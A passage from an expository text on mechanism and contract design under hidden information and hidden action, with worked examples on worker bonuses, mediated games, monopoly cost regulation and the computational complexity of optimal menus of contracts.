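Obedience means taking the recommended action because it is in one's interest. The mediator cannot force anyone. Let π(y, a | r) be the probability that the mechanism chooses decision y and recommendations a when the reports are r, and let uᵢ(y, a, θ) be agent i's utility, payments included. A dishonest agent chooses a false report rᵢ and also a plan δ, which gives the action they will really take for each decision and recommendation they might hear. Honesty and obedience are a best reply on average if, for every true type θᵢ, every report rᵢ and every plan δ,

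Σ P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) Σ π(y, a | θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(y, a, θ) ≥ Σ P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) Σ π(y, a | rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(y, (δ(y, aᵢ), a₋ᵢ), θ)

On each side, the outer sum runs over the others' possible types and the inner sum over decisions and recommendations. If δ is obedience, the inequality is the usual condition that the agent must not gain by lying. If rᵢ is the true type, it is the condition that an honest agent must not gain by disobeying. The inequality also covers every double deviation, in which the agent lies about their type and then departs from the recommended action. With three possible actions, an agent has 27 plans for each decision and can combine any of them with any report.

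### A lie that pays only with disobedience

Suppose a firm cannot tell skilled from unskilled staff. It advises anyone who reports "skilled" to work, and pays them 8 if their job succeeds and nothing if it fails. It advises anyone who reports "unskilled" to shirk, and pays them a flat 3. A job always succeeds if the person works and succeeds half the time if they shirk. Working costs a skilled person 2 and an unskilled person 6.

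| Report | Action | Skilled person earns | Unskilled person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skilled" | Work | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| "Skilled" | Shirk | ½ × 8 = 4 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| "Unskilled" | Work | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| "Unskilled" | Shirk | 3 | 3 |

Skilled people do best by being honest and working. Unskilled people earn 3 if they are honest and obedient. If they lie but work as advised, they earn 2. If they are honest but disobey by working for the flat 3, they lose 3. A firm that checked for lying and disobedience separately would find nothing wrong, but an unskilled person who claims to be skilled and then shirks earns 4.

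A smaller bonus solves the problem. With a bonus of w, a skilled person who is honest and works earns w − 2. This must be at least the flat payment of 3, so w must be at least 5. An unskilled person who lies and shirks earns ½w, which must not exceed 3, so w can be at most 6. Any bonus between 5 and 6 also rules out the other deviations, because a skilled person who shirks earns at most 3, and an unskilled person who lies and works earns nothing or makes a loss.

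This repair is free because shirkers fail often enough. If shirking succeeded three quarters of the time, the unskilled would stay honest only if ¾w were at most 3, which limits the bonus to 4. The skilled would still need 5, so the firm would have to raise the flat pay as well. Skilled people would work only if w − 2 were at least ¾w, which requires a bonus of at least 8. An unskilled person who lied and shirked would then earn 6 on average, so the flat pay would have to double to 6.

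The two hidden things together cost the firm more than each does alone. Stay with the case where shirking succeeds three quarters of the time, and suppose nobody signs up for less than a net 3:

- If the firm could watch people work, it could pay 5 to those who report "skilled" and 3 to the rest. A liar would have to do the work, and would lose 1.
- If it could see who was skilled but not who worked, it would pay the skilled 8 and the unskilled 3.
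- If it can see neither, it pays 8 and 6.

So hidden skill causes no loss while the work is visible, but a loss of 3 for every unskilled person once the work is hidden. Tian (2026) shows in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* that hidden information and hidden action interact, which can make the total loss larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

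A fine would be cheaper than higher flat pay. With a bonus of 5 for success and a fine of 3 for failure, an unskilled person who lied and shirked would earn ¾ × 5 − ¼ × 3 = 3, which is no more than the flat pay. The fine works only for staff who can afford to pay it.

### Why honest and obedient mechanisms are enough

The revelation principle holds even for mechanisms in which people send coded messages, lie routinely and treat the mediator's advice as a hint. Gibbard gave its earliest version in 1973, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Myerson with its most general form.

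In any equilibrium of any mechanism, an agent of type θᵢ sends a message sᵢ(θᵢ), receives a reply mᵢ and then takes the action bᵢ(θᵢ, mᵢ). The designer can build a new mechanism that asks agents for their types instead. As in the proof for hidden preferences alone, it turns the reported types into messages and runs the original mechanism on them. It then recommends to each agent the action that an agent of the reported type would have taken after the reply.

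Suppose an agent of type θᵢ could gain in the new mechanism by reporting rᵢ and then following a plan δ. The same agent could have made the same gain in the original mechanism by sending the message sᵢ(rᵢ), working out the action bᵢ(rᵢ, mᵢ) and applying δ to that action. This is impossible because the agent's original strategy was already optimal. The mediator passes on only the action and not the reply behind it, so the agent learns no more than before and has no deviation that the original mechanism lacked.

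The proof of the revelation principle assumes that every type can send every message, so the principle can fail when some lies are impossible, for example because a claim needs a certificate. The principle also doesn't rule out other equilibria. *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (Hammond, 1989) describes a 1984 result by Joel Demski and David Sappington that two agents who know about each other can move together to an untruthful equilibrium that leaves both better off.

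When the mechanism runs for several rounds, agents learn new things that the designer does not know, such as whether they shirked in the first round. In Tian's version of the principle, agents therefore report their whole private history, including past actions, not just their current type. Each false report must be unprofitable even if the agent follows it with the best later choices. Tian also notes that in games with several stages the principle can fail under sequential equilibrium, a strict standard for what agents believe and do after unexpected events, though it holds under a looser standard.

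### Why obedience is seldom a dominant strategy

In a second-price auction, Ana can ignore what Ben does, but when agents take hidden actions, her best action usually depends on his. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* shows this with a two-player game adapted from Robert Aumann. Neither player has private information, so obedience is the only issue. Ana and Ben can each insist or yield in a dispute. The table gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's.

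| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Ana insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben would both like to yield, but if Ana expects Ben to yield, she does better to insist. They could toss a coin to decide who insists, which gives each an average of 3. A mediator can do better by picking one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only Ana insists, only Ben insists) and telling each person only their own part.

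If the mediator tells Ana to insist, she knows that Ben will yield, so she gets 5 by insisting and would get 4 by yielding. If the mediator tells her to yield, Ben is equally likely to have been told to yield or to insist. She expects 2.5 from either action, so she has no reason to disobey. The same is true of Ben, and each gets 3.33 on average.

No mediator can give both of them more than that. Ana will obey advice to yield only if, given that advice, Ben is at least as likely to insist as to yield. So both yielding can be no more likely than only Ben insisting and, by the same reasoning, no more likely than only Ana insisting. The probability that both yield is therefore at most one third. Their payoffs total 8 when both yield and at most 6 otherwise, so the average total is at most 6⅔.

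All of this depends on the other person obeying the mediator. If Ben ignored the mediator and always yielded, Ana should always insist, and if he always insisted, she should always yield. The advice also has to stay private, since Ana would insist if she overheard the mediator telling Ben to yield.

One agent's lie can also make another better off disobeying the mediator. Suppose only Ben knows whether a bridge has flooded, and the mediator uses his report to send Ana over the bridge or by the long road. If Ben lies, Ana is better off ignoring the advice, even though nothing he does on the road affects her.

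A designer can sometimes make obedience a dominant strategy by paying more. Suppose two people work on a joint project, and working costs each of them 2. The project always succeeds if both work, succeeds half the time if only one does, and succeeds a quarter of the time if neither does. If each expects the other to work, a bonus of 4 each for success is enough, because working raises the chance of success by a half. If the other shirks, working raises it by only a quarter, so making work a dominant strategy takes a bonus of 8, twice as much. If the project always failed unless both worked, no bonus for success could make work dominant, because working alone would never earn the bonus.

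What usually remains is a weaker guarantee. Hammond calls a strategy type-dominant if it is best whatever types the others have, provided they follow their own such strategies. Applied to hidden actions, this means that for every list of types θ, every report rᵢ and every plan δ,

Σ π(y, a | θ) uᵢ(y, a, θ) ≥ Σ π(y, a | rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(y, (δ(y, aᵢ), a₋ᵢ), θ)

This is ex post incentive compatibility with obedience added, so agents have to trust the others to be obedient as well as honest.

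With private values and no hidden actions, ex post incentive compatibility is equivalent to strategy-proofness. Hidden actions break this equivalence because an agent may shirk where no honest and obedient type would, and the ex post condition does not ensure that the other agents still want to be honest and obedient when that happens. For example, the joint project with a bonus of 4 satisfies the ex post condition, but working is not worthwhile if the other person shirks.

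Being truthful and obedient can still be a dominant strategy when other agents' conduct doesn't matter to the agent. This condition always holds when there is only one agent. It also holds in the firm's job scheme with a bonus between 5 and 6, however many people the firm employs, as long as each person's pay depends only on their own report and job.

### Computing the best mechanism for one agent

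With one agent and finite lists of types, actions and decisions, the designer can find the best mechanism by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints. Let f(θ) be the probability of type θ and let U be the designer's own payoff. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y, a | θ). The designer maximises

Σ f(θ) Σ π(y, a | θ) U(y, a, θ)

subject to, for every true type θ and every report r,

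Σ π(y, a | θ) u(y, a, θ) ≥ Σ π(y, a | r) max_b u(y, b, θ)

The probabilities for each type must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side is what type θ earns by reporting r and then choosing the best action b for each decision, so one inequality covers every plan of disobedience. When r is the true type, the inequality reduces to obedience. The designer can calculate each maximum before solving the program, because the agent knows the decision before acting and no one else's action is uncertain. The probabilities are then the only unknowns, and they enter linearly.

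The unknowns are probabilities because lotteries can help. Suppose the firm in the job example could offer only the job with a bonus of 8, the flat 3, or nothing. It could give people who report "skilled" the job with probability q and nothing otherwise. An unskilled liar who shirked would earn 4q on average, and an honest skilled person 6q. Both types are honest if q is between ½ and ¾. The firm loses some skilled people's work under the lottery, so it would lower the bonus instead if it could.

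The program is small with ten types, five actions and twenty decisions, when it has 1,000 unknowns and 100 incentive constraints. It grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two types and two actions each have 1,024 possible lists of types and 1,024 lists of recommendations, so the program has over a million unknowns for every decision.

### What is easy and what is hard to compute

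A finite list of decisions is restrictive, since a bonus could be any amount of money. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, keep one agent with finitely many types and actions but let the designer choose from any closed convex set, such as the set of all non-negative pay schedules. They assume that the agent's payoff is linear in the designer's choice, apart from a constant, and that the designer's payoff is concave in it.

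They prove that the best mechanism needs at most one schedule for each pair of reported type and recommended action. If a mechanism used several schedules for the same pair, the designer could replace them with their average. An honest and obedient agent would earn the same, and a liar would earn no more because they could no longer tailor their disobedience to each schedule. The designer would do at least as well because of concavity.

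The program is still non-linear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown payments. Gan and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, so that a ¾ chance of a bonus of 8 becomes the number 6. This gives a convex program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of types, the number of actions and the dimension of the schedules. If payments have no upper limit, there may be no exact optimum, since the designer may keep gaining by offering ever larger payments with smaller probability. In that case, the algorithm comes as close to the best value as the designer wants.

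The problem becomes much harder if the designer has to use a simpler mechanism. Gan and colleagues compare three kinds of problem. In contract design, the designer chooses how pay depends on results. In persuasion, a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver whose type is private. In a leader-follower game, a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower of unknown type responds. In the table, "hard" means that, unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a value arbitrarily close to the best one.

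| Problem | Same rule for every type | One rule per reported type, no recommendation | Lottery over rules and recommended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract design | Hard | Hard | Polynomial time |
| Persuasion | Hard | Trivial | Polynomial time |
| Leader-follower game | Hard | Hard | Polynomial time |

The trivial case arises because a sender who makes no recommendation reveals no information. For the leader-follower game, Gan and colleagues prove a stronger result about rules that vary with the reported type. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a 1/K^(1−ε) fraction of the best value, where K is the number of types and ε is any constant above zero.

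Lotteries make the problem easier because the designer no longer has to choose a single action for each type. Without lotteries, ten types and five actions allow almost ten million possible assignments of actions to types. The best schedules for any one assignment are easy to find, but the designer still has to pick the right assignment. With lotteries, each type can take several actions with different probabilities, which the designer can adjust smoothly.

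The same contrast appears when only preferences are hidden and no money changes hands. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014) that finding the best mechanism without lotteries is NP-complete, whether honesty has to be a dominant strategy or only a best reply on average. Allowing lotteries makes the problem tractable, and the designer does at least as well and sometimes better.

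The designer may also be able to buy information about the agent's type before choosing a mechanism, for example by holding an interview or offering an internship. Gan and colleagues assume that a more revealing test costs more, and look for the test with the best balance of benefit and cost. They can find it in polynomial time if they can divide the designer's possible beliefs about the agent into a manageable number of regions, with the designer's payoff concave on each. In general the problem is hard in the same sense as in the table. In both cases, the calculation assumes that the probabilities of the types and the agent's payoffs are known. A designer who has to learn them from the agent's behaviour gives the agent a reason to behave differently.

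## Contracts when results mix ability and effort

In the previous section's job scheme, hidden skill cost the firm money only when the work was hidden too. Hidden actions do not always add to the cost. Economists found an important exception in monopoly regulation, where a government can read a firm's accounts but cannot tell whether a low cost comes from favourable conditions or from hard work.

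### A menu of cost-sharing contracts

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, wrote the observed cost of a project as inefficiency minus effort:

C = β − e

The firm's manager knows the inefficiency β and chooses the effort e. The government sees only the cost C, which it repays along with a fee s. Suppose that the manager's disutility from effort is e²/2, so that the manager gains s − e²/2 and refuses the project if this is negative. Suppose that β is 2 or 2.25 with equal probability, and that the government wants the project done at the lowest expected outlay, C + s.

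If the government knew β, it would ask for an effort of 1, because one more unit of effort saves 1 and adds e to the manager's disutility. It would pay a fee of 0.5. The outlay would be 1.5 for the efficient firm and 1.75 for the inefficient one, or 1.625 on average.

If the government does not know β, the efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, put the difficulty simply: a more efficient firm can always match a less efficient firm's cost with less effort. If the inefficient firm has to put in effort e for a fee of e²/2, the efficient firm can reach the same cost with an effort of e − ¼. It then pockets

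e²/2 − (e − ¼)²/2 = e/4 − 1/32

The government has to leave the efficient firm at least this much, or it will lie. Economists call such a gain an information rent. It grows with the effort that the government asks of the *inefficient* firm, so the government can save money by asking that firm for less. Its average outlay is

½(1.5 + e/4 − 1/32) + ½(2.25 − e + e²/2)

which is smallest at e = 0.75.

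| | Efficient firm (β = 2) | Inefficient firm (β = 2.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.75 |
| Observed cost | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fee | 0.656 | 0.281 |
| Cost of effort to the manager | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| Rent | 0.156 | 0 |
| Government's outlay | 1.656 | 1.781 |

The average outlay is 1.719, against 1.625 with full information. The inefficient firm has no reason to imitate the efficient one, since reaching a cost of 1 would take an effort of 1.25, and the manager's disutility from that effort, 0.781, exceeds the fee of 0.656. Simpler contracts lead to higher outlays. A single fixed price must be 1.75 for both firms to accept it. If the government reimbursed every cost and did not reward effort, neither manager would exert any effort, and the average outlay would be 2.125.

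Laffont and Tirole solved the problem for a continuous range of types. They also counted the firm's gain as part of society's gain, so that a rent is costly only because the government has to raise the money through taxes that distort the economy. Let λ be the extra cost to society of raising one unit of money, F(β) the probability that a firm is at least as efficient as type β, f(β) the density of types at β, and ψ(e) the manager's cost of effort. The best effort for type β then satisfies

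ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] · [F(β)/f(β)] · ψ″(e)

Asking type β for slightly less effort gives up some savings on firms of that type, whose number f measures, but it also cuts the rent of every more efficient firm, whose number F measures. F is zero for the most efficient type, so that firm makes the full effort. The solution assumes that F/f does not fall as β rises. A government that cares only about its outlay behaves as if λ were very large. The inefficient firm in the example makes an effort of 0.75 under such a government and would make 0.95 if λ were 0.25.

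The government can carry out this solution with a menu of simple contracts. As described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the firm announces an expected cost and receives a lump sum plus a share of any overrun, both of which depend on the announcement. The most efficient firm picks a fixed-price contract, under which the government pays no share of an overrun. Less efficient firms pick contracts under which the government pays part of the overrun, so they put in less effort. High costs can therefore occur even when the regulator has chosen the contracts well.

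A regulator may not need the full menu. The Academy cites William Rogerson's finding that, if effort costs are quadratic and types are uniformly distributed, a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement captures at least three quarters of the social surplus from the best menu. Some American regulators have offered firms this kind of choice. Consistent with the model, telephone companies under price caps charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than those whose prices followed their costs. But efficient firms have more reason to choose price caps, so the difference partly reflects which firms chose them.

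### Why hidden effort causes no separate loss

If a firm reports β truthfully and delivers a cost of C, its effort must have been β − C. The government can therefore require a particular cost and pay nothing if the actual cost differs. An honest firm that chose a different effort would show a different cost in its accounts, so the government never has to pay extra to get the effort it wants.

The problem is then the same as one with a hidden type alone, in which reaching a cost of C gives the firm's manager a disutility of (β − C)²/2. The efficient firm's best lie is still a double deviation, because it reports 2.25 and then makes an effort of 0.5 when the government expects 0.75. But after that report the firm must reach a cost of 1.5, which requires an effort of exactly 0.5, and the rent of 0.156 is already enough to deter the lie.

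Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, use this property to classify models. They call a model one of hidden information if the planner could infer every action from what it observes once it knew the agent's private information, and one of hidden action, or moral hazard, only if noise prevents the inference.

Hidden effort does matter in one respect. If the government could see effort as well as cost, it could add the two and learn the firm's type, β.

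The inference also needs a separate result for each thing the firm can do unseen. Suppose a water company can cut its costs either by working harder or by letting quality slip. The regulator can't tell from a low cost which it did. The Academy describes how Laffont and Tirole handled this in their 1993 book. If customers can judge quality before they buy, sales serve as a second result, and the regulator can reward high sales to encourage quality and low costs to encourage effort. If customers discover the quality only afterwards, and the manager cares mostly about current earnings, the regulator has to use the share of costs it repays to encourage both. The more it values quality, the larger that share should be.

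### When luck enters the accounts

Real costs also depend on the weather, prices and accidents. Suppose the observed cost is β − e plus a random term that averages zero. The Academy notes that this term changes nothing if both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, and types vary continuously. When a contract shares overruns in a fixed proportion, the average payment depends only on the average cost, which the random term doesn't affect.

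With two types the government has to do slightly more. Under a cost-sharing contract that pays 1.406 plus a quarter of the cost, the inefficient firm makes an effort of 0.75 and breaks even, as before. An efficient firm that took this contract would no longer have to hit a cost of exactly 1.5, so it would also make an effort of 0.75. Its average cost would fall to 1.25 and it would gain 0.188, more than the 0.156 in the table. The government can deter this by adding a fine proportional to the squared gap between the actual cost and 1.5, and raising the fee by the average fine that luck alone would cause. An honest firm is then no worse off on average. If the fine is ten times the squared gap, the efficient firm gains only 0.158 by lying, and heavier fines bring this gain as close to 0.156 as the government likes.

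Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992), in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*, studied both linear and quadratic schedules. Linear schedules work for any unbiased noise, but the designer has to know the noise's variance to set the fee in a quadratic one.

The remedy fails if the firm cannot pay the fine. With the fine just described, an overrun of 0.5 costs the firm 2.5, more than the government's whole outlay on the project. Limited liability is a lower limit on what an agent can end up with. Caillaud and colleagues show its effect in a model by David Baron and David Besanko, in which the planner can pay for an audit that measures the firm's cost with some error. If fines are unlimited, the planner audits rarely, imposes very large fines, and comes close to the full-information result. If fines have a ceiling, the planner audits every firm that reports a productivity below some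 threshold and fines it if the measured cost looks too low for the report. The planner never audits the other firms, which keep their rents.

In the audit model the firm makes no effort, so limited liability only raises the cost of dealing with the hidden type. The job scheme had both hidden ability and hidden effort, and the employer had to raise the flat pay of unskilled workers only because it could not fine workers who failed.

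### Information that arrives after signing

So far, the firm has known its inefficiency before signing. Suppose instead that the government signs a contract today for a project next year, and that the firm will learn only next year, in private, whether its inefficiency is 2 or 2.25. The government can offer a fixed price of 1.625. The firm will make an effort of 1 in either case, gaining 0.125 if its inefficiency is 2 and losing 0.125 if it is 2.25. It expects to break even, so it accepts. The government pays what it would pay with full information, even though the firm's type and action are both hidden when it does the work.

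This result depends entirely on the firm signing before it learns its inefficiency. If it could walk away after learning that its inefficiency was 2.25, the government's average outlay would return to 1.719.

Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, prove a general version, in which an agent's type changes over many periods and the agent also takes hidden actions. Their first step is to separate what is new in each period's type from what the past already predicted. Let Gₜ be the distribution of the period-t type given the earlier types, actions and decisions. They replace the type θₜ by its rank in that distribution,

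εₜ = Gₜ(θₜ | earlier types, actions and decisions)

For example, εₜ = 0.9 means that the type is at the 90th percentile of its distribution given its history. Each εₜ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 regardless of what happened before, so it contains only new information.

They then fix any rule for decisions and actions that some payments can make honest, obedient agents follow. The agent's average gain, given the first type, is the same as if the designer could observe every later εₜ directly, apart from a constant that does not depend on the type. Eső and Szentes call this an irrelevance theorem. The designer pays rent only for what the agent knew at the time of signing. The theorem has four main premises:

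- The agent's payoff is linear in money.
- The designer commits to the contract, and the agent signs it after learning the first type but before learning the later ones.
- Types vary continuously, and small changes in types and actions have limited effects on payoffs and on later types.
- An agent of a slightly different type could always choose an action that gives the observed results the same probabilities, so the designer cannot expose a type by demanding an action and checking the result.

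The proof resembles the argument about buyers and sellers in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. An agent could claim a slightly different first type, report all later news truthfully and adjust each action so that the results fit the claim. Honesty is optimal only if the agent can't benefit from this, which fixes how fast the agent's gain changes with the first type. The agent can deviate in the same way when the designer can see the later news, so the gain changes at the same rate in both cases. This step requires the news to be independent of the first type, because otherwise a lie about the first type would distort the later reports.

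Two extreme cases, which Laffont and Tirole attribute to Baron and Besanko and to Kevin Roberts, show how much the first type can matter. If the firm draws a new, independent inefficiency each year and signs a single contract at the start, all the distortion falls in the first year. In the example, the government would pay 1.719 on average in the first year and 1.625 in each later one. If the inefficiency never changes, the first report reveals it for every year, and the best plan repeats the one-year contract at 1.719 each time. Between these extremes, the rent depends on how well today's type predicts tomorrow's. In Eső and Szentes's example of an investor and an adviser whose skill drifts over time, the adviser earns a rent only on initial skill, and the distortions fade in the long run.

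The theorem compares the cost of the same rule in two situations, but a designer who sees the later news can carry out more rules than one who has to rely on reports. Eső and Szentes therefore suggest first solving the problem as if the designer saw the news, then checking whether the solution can still be carried out when the agent reports it. They prove that it can, at least approximately, if each type depends on the past only through the previous period, preferences satisfy some regularity conditions, the designer sees an informative signal of type and action, and the decisions and actions rise with the type.

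### Hidden income and hidden saving

An agent whose payoff is linear in money can absorb any gain or loss, but a poor farmer cannot and wants insurance against bad harvests. An insurer that cannot see the harvest can still get honest reports by making its payments more loan than gift, so that a farmer who claims a bad harvest receives money now and accepts less later. This exchange is worthwhile only to a farmer who has really had a bad harvest.

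If farmers can also save in secret, the exchange sorts them less well. A farmer with a good harvest can claim a bad one, save the money and spend it when the lower payments arrive. Doepke and Townsend (2006), in *Dynamic mechanism design with hidden income and hidden actions*, describe an extreme case due to Franklin Allen, in which the agent can secretly borrow and save on perfect market terms. Every agent then sends whichever reports bring the largest total transfer, whatever their income, so the insurer can offer nothing beyond what borrowing and lending already provide.

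Doepke and Townsend found that when the hidden action is an investment with a risky, unseen return, insurance breaks down completely only if the expected return is about equal to, or slightly above, the market's. In that case, the best contract amounts to plain borrowing and lending. Outside this fairly narrow range the insurer can do better, because it can still learn something about an agent's income from the agent's willingness to trade money now for money later.

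These contracts are hard to compute because of double deviations. An agent who lies about income can then follow any plan that gives an action for every transfer and recommendation. With three actions and ten possible transfers, there are 3³⁰ such plans, or about 200 trillion, for each lie. Doepke and Townsend avoid listing them by having the planner set an upper limit on the utility a liar can get after each transfer and recommendation. One set of constraints keeps the utility from every action within these limits, and another makes honesty at least as good as the sum of the limits. The first set has only 10 × 3² = 90 constraints for each lie.

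### Losses that do not add up

Measuring the harm from a hidden type and the harm from a hidden action separately and adding the two can be misleading. Tian shows why by comparing four regimes, in which the designer sees types and actions, only actions, only types, or neither.

The cost example already has this feature. If the government sees either effort or type, it can work out the other, and it pays 1.625. There is therefore no loss when only one is hidden, but there is a loss of 0.094 when both are. If we introduce the frictions one at a time, we attribute the whole loss to the second, so Tian gives two ways of dividing it, one for each order.

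The loss from both frictions together can also be smaller than the sum of the losses each causes alone. If a project is worth 20 and either friction alone makes the designer give it up, then each alone causes a loss of 20, and so do the two together.

Tian attributes the difficulty to how differently the two frictions work. A hidden type forces the designer to pay rents, which can be subtracted from the value of the decision. A hidden action limits which actions the designer can bring about, and no single deduction from the value captures that limit. Hidden work alone did more harm than hidden skill alone in the job scheme, but Tian finds no general ranking of the two frictions.

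### Why some menus need only two contracts

Laffont and Tirole's menu can contain a different contract for every type. Kwon (2017), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard with Multidimensional Types*, studied a case in which two contracts are always enough. Each agent chooses between two actions and privately knows the cost of each. The designer sees only the result, and the probability of each result depends on the action, not on who takes it.

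Suppose a firm hires inspectors who can be careful or quick.

| Type | Cost of being careful | Cost of being quick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the firm wants both B and C to be careful and writes a separate contract for each. B could take C's contract and still be careful, at the same cost of 3, so B's own contract must pay a careful inspector at least as much on average. The same is true of C, so both contracts pay a careful inspector the same on average, and the firm can offer just one of them. Since there are only two actions, the firm needs at most two contracts, however many types there are.

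The last column alone determines which inspectors should be careful. Kwon proves that types can be ordered by the difference between their two costs, with a cutoff separating those who take one action from those who take the other. The level of the costs determines who earns a rent. For C to accept, the contract for careful work must pay at least 7 on average, and B then gains at least 4.

A designer who knows an agent's costs can often avoid rents by selling the project to the agent for a fixed price equal to the whole expected gain. The agent then keeps all the results and so has every reason to choose well. But Kwon shows that when three or more types participate and their costs all differ, some types keep a rent even if agents are risk-neutral and can pay any fine. The proof assumes that the value of pay and the cost of the action are separate terms in the agent's utility, but it assumes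 almost nothing about the results.

Kwon's types differ in their costs. In *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2011) instead give agents private information about how likely each effort is to succeed. Many types still get the same contract. The agents least likely to succeed receive a constant payment and no rent, so they have no financial reason to work hard. If agents are risk-neutral, a middle group also shares a contract, but its pay varies with results and it earns a rent. Kwon notes that two agents with the same contract may choose different actions in this setting.

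### How hard it is to find the best menu

With more actions, the best menu can be large, and it is much harder to find if the designer cannot use lotteries, as the previous section described. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) prove in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that, for some fixed fraction below 1, it is NP-hard to find a contract or a menu that earns at least that fraction of the best possible profit, even with only five actions. The problem becomes tractable if the number of types is fixed, because the designer can then try every assignment of actions to types.

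A linear contract pays the agent a constant share of the designer's reward. With n actions and T types that all have the same action costs, the best linear contract earns at least on the order of 1/(n log T) of the largest total gain that the designer and agent could produce together, and in some cases it earns no more than that order.

*A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the simplest version of the contract problem is as hard as the general one. In the simplest version, every agent is equally productive, and a type is a single number that multiplies the cost of every action. Researchers had hoped this version would be easier, because auction problems that are hard when each bidder has many private numbers often become easy when each has only one.

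The method turns any general problem into a simple one. It creates a new action for every pair of a type and an action, so a problem with 10 types and 5 actions becomes one with 11 types and 51 actions. It then makes the types' costs, success rates and frequencies grow or shrink exponentially from one type to the next, which leads each type towards the actions meant for it. Some types may still choose an action meant for another, and most of the proof deals with these cases. A good contract for the new problem can be converted in polynomial time into an almost equally good one for the old problem.

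Earlier hardness results therefore carry over to types described by a single number. With K types, it is NP-hard to find a single contract that earns 1/K^(1−δ) of the best single contract's profit, for any δ between 0 and 1. It is also NP-hard to find a menu that earns any constant fraction of the best menu's profit. Castiglioni and colleagues also showed that a menu's advantage over a single contract can grow in proportion to the number of actions, even when each type is one number. A single contract therefore doesn't always earn a fixed fraction of what a menu earns, which settles a question Guruganesh and colleagues had left open.

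These are NP-hardness results, so they rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. They don't show that finding the best contract takes exponential time.

The hard cases also depend on limits on the contracts allowed, since the agent's pay cannot fall below zero and the menu offers fixed contracts rather than lotteries. Castiglioni and colleagues show that when the agent's type is a single number, the difficulty disappears if the designer may charge the agent for bad results and the probabilities of the results are linearly independent across actions. Independence lets the designer set the average pay for each action separately. A single contract is then as good as any menu, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

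### When one ratio is enough

In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) show that one problem with hidden types, hidden effort and several competing agents has a simple solution. The designer assigns a single task to at most one agent. An agent's type is its cost of effort c and its probability p of success with effort. Without effort the task always fails, and the designer pays only for success.

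An agent who receives a payment α for success and makes the effort expects to gain

pα − c = p(α − c/p)

Effort is worthwhile exactly when α is at least c/p. The factor p in front multiplies the gain from every report equally, so it never changes which report is best. Only the ratio c/p affects the agent's choices, so the two private numbers, c and p, can be treated as one.

Suppose one contractor has a cost of 2 and succeeds half the time, so the ratio of cost to success probability is 4. Another has a cost of 2.4 and succeeds four times in five, for a ratio of 3. The designer can ask both for their ratios, give the task to the contractor who reports the lower one, and pay that contractor the other's reported ratio upon success, as in a second-price auction. The second contractor then wins and has an expected profit of 0.8 × 4 − 2.4 = 0.8. If the first contractor won by claiming a ratio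 of 2, the payment for success would be 3. Working would bring in 1.5 on average and cost 2, so the contractor would do nothing and earn nothing. Lying and then shirking doesn't help here because an idle contractor never succeeds, whereas idle workers in the job scheme often did.

This auction is strategy-proof, but it may not maximize the designer's profit, because an agent with a low ratio may have a low cost but seldom succeed. Bollini and colleagues prove that payments can make truthful reporting optimal exactly when an agent's chance of getting the task never rises with its ratio. They give each reported ratio a score that accounts for the likely success and the rents that the assignment creates, then assign the task to the agent with the highest positive score. This takes polynomial time and doesn't require listing every combination of types. The designer gains nothing from lotteries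 and can make honesty a dominant strategy without lowering average profit.

Hidden effort alone does not reduce the designer's earnings in this model. A designer who knew an agent's type could pay exactly c/p for success, which leaves the agent with no rent and just enough reason to work. The loss comes from hidden types. With N agents and K types each, the best mechanism is guaranteed to earn only 1/(NK) of what a designer who knew the types would earn, and in the worst cases it earns no more than a constant multiple of that. A simple rule achieves this guarantee. The designer picks one agent and one payment in advance, and assigns the task to that agent if their reported ratio c/p does not exceed the payment.

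This simplicity disappears with several tasks, because an agent may have a low ratio for one task and a high ratio for another, so the types no longer fall into a single order. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents, two tasks and two types each in which no best mechanism exists. The designer can always earn a little more by making certain assignments less often and paying more for success in them. This keeps the agent's average payment the same while the average cost of effort shrinks towards zero. For any fixed number of agents, a linear program can find a mechanism whose profit is within any chosen percentage of the highest profit that such mechanisms approach.

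## Payments made after the work is seen

A VCG mechanism computes its payments from the plan it chooses, on the assumption that the plan will be carried out. That assumption is reasonable when an auctioneer only has to hand over a painting, but a plan that depends on people's work can fail after the payments are made.

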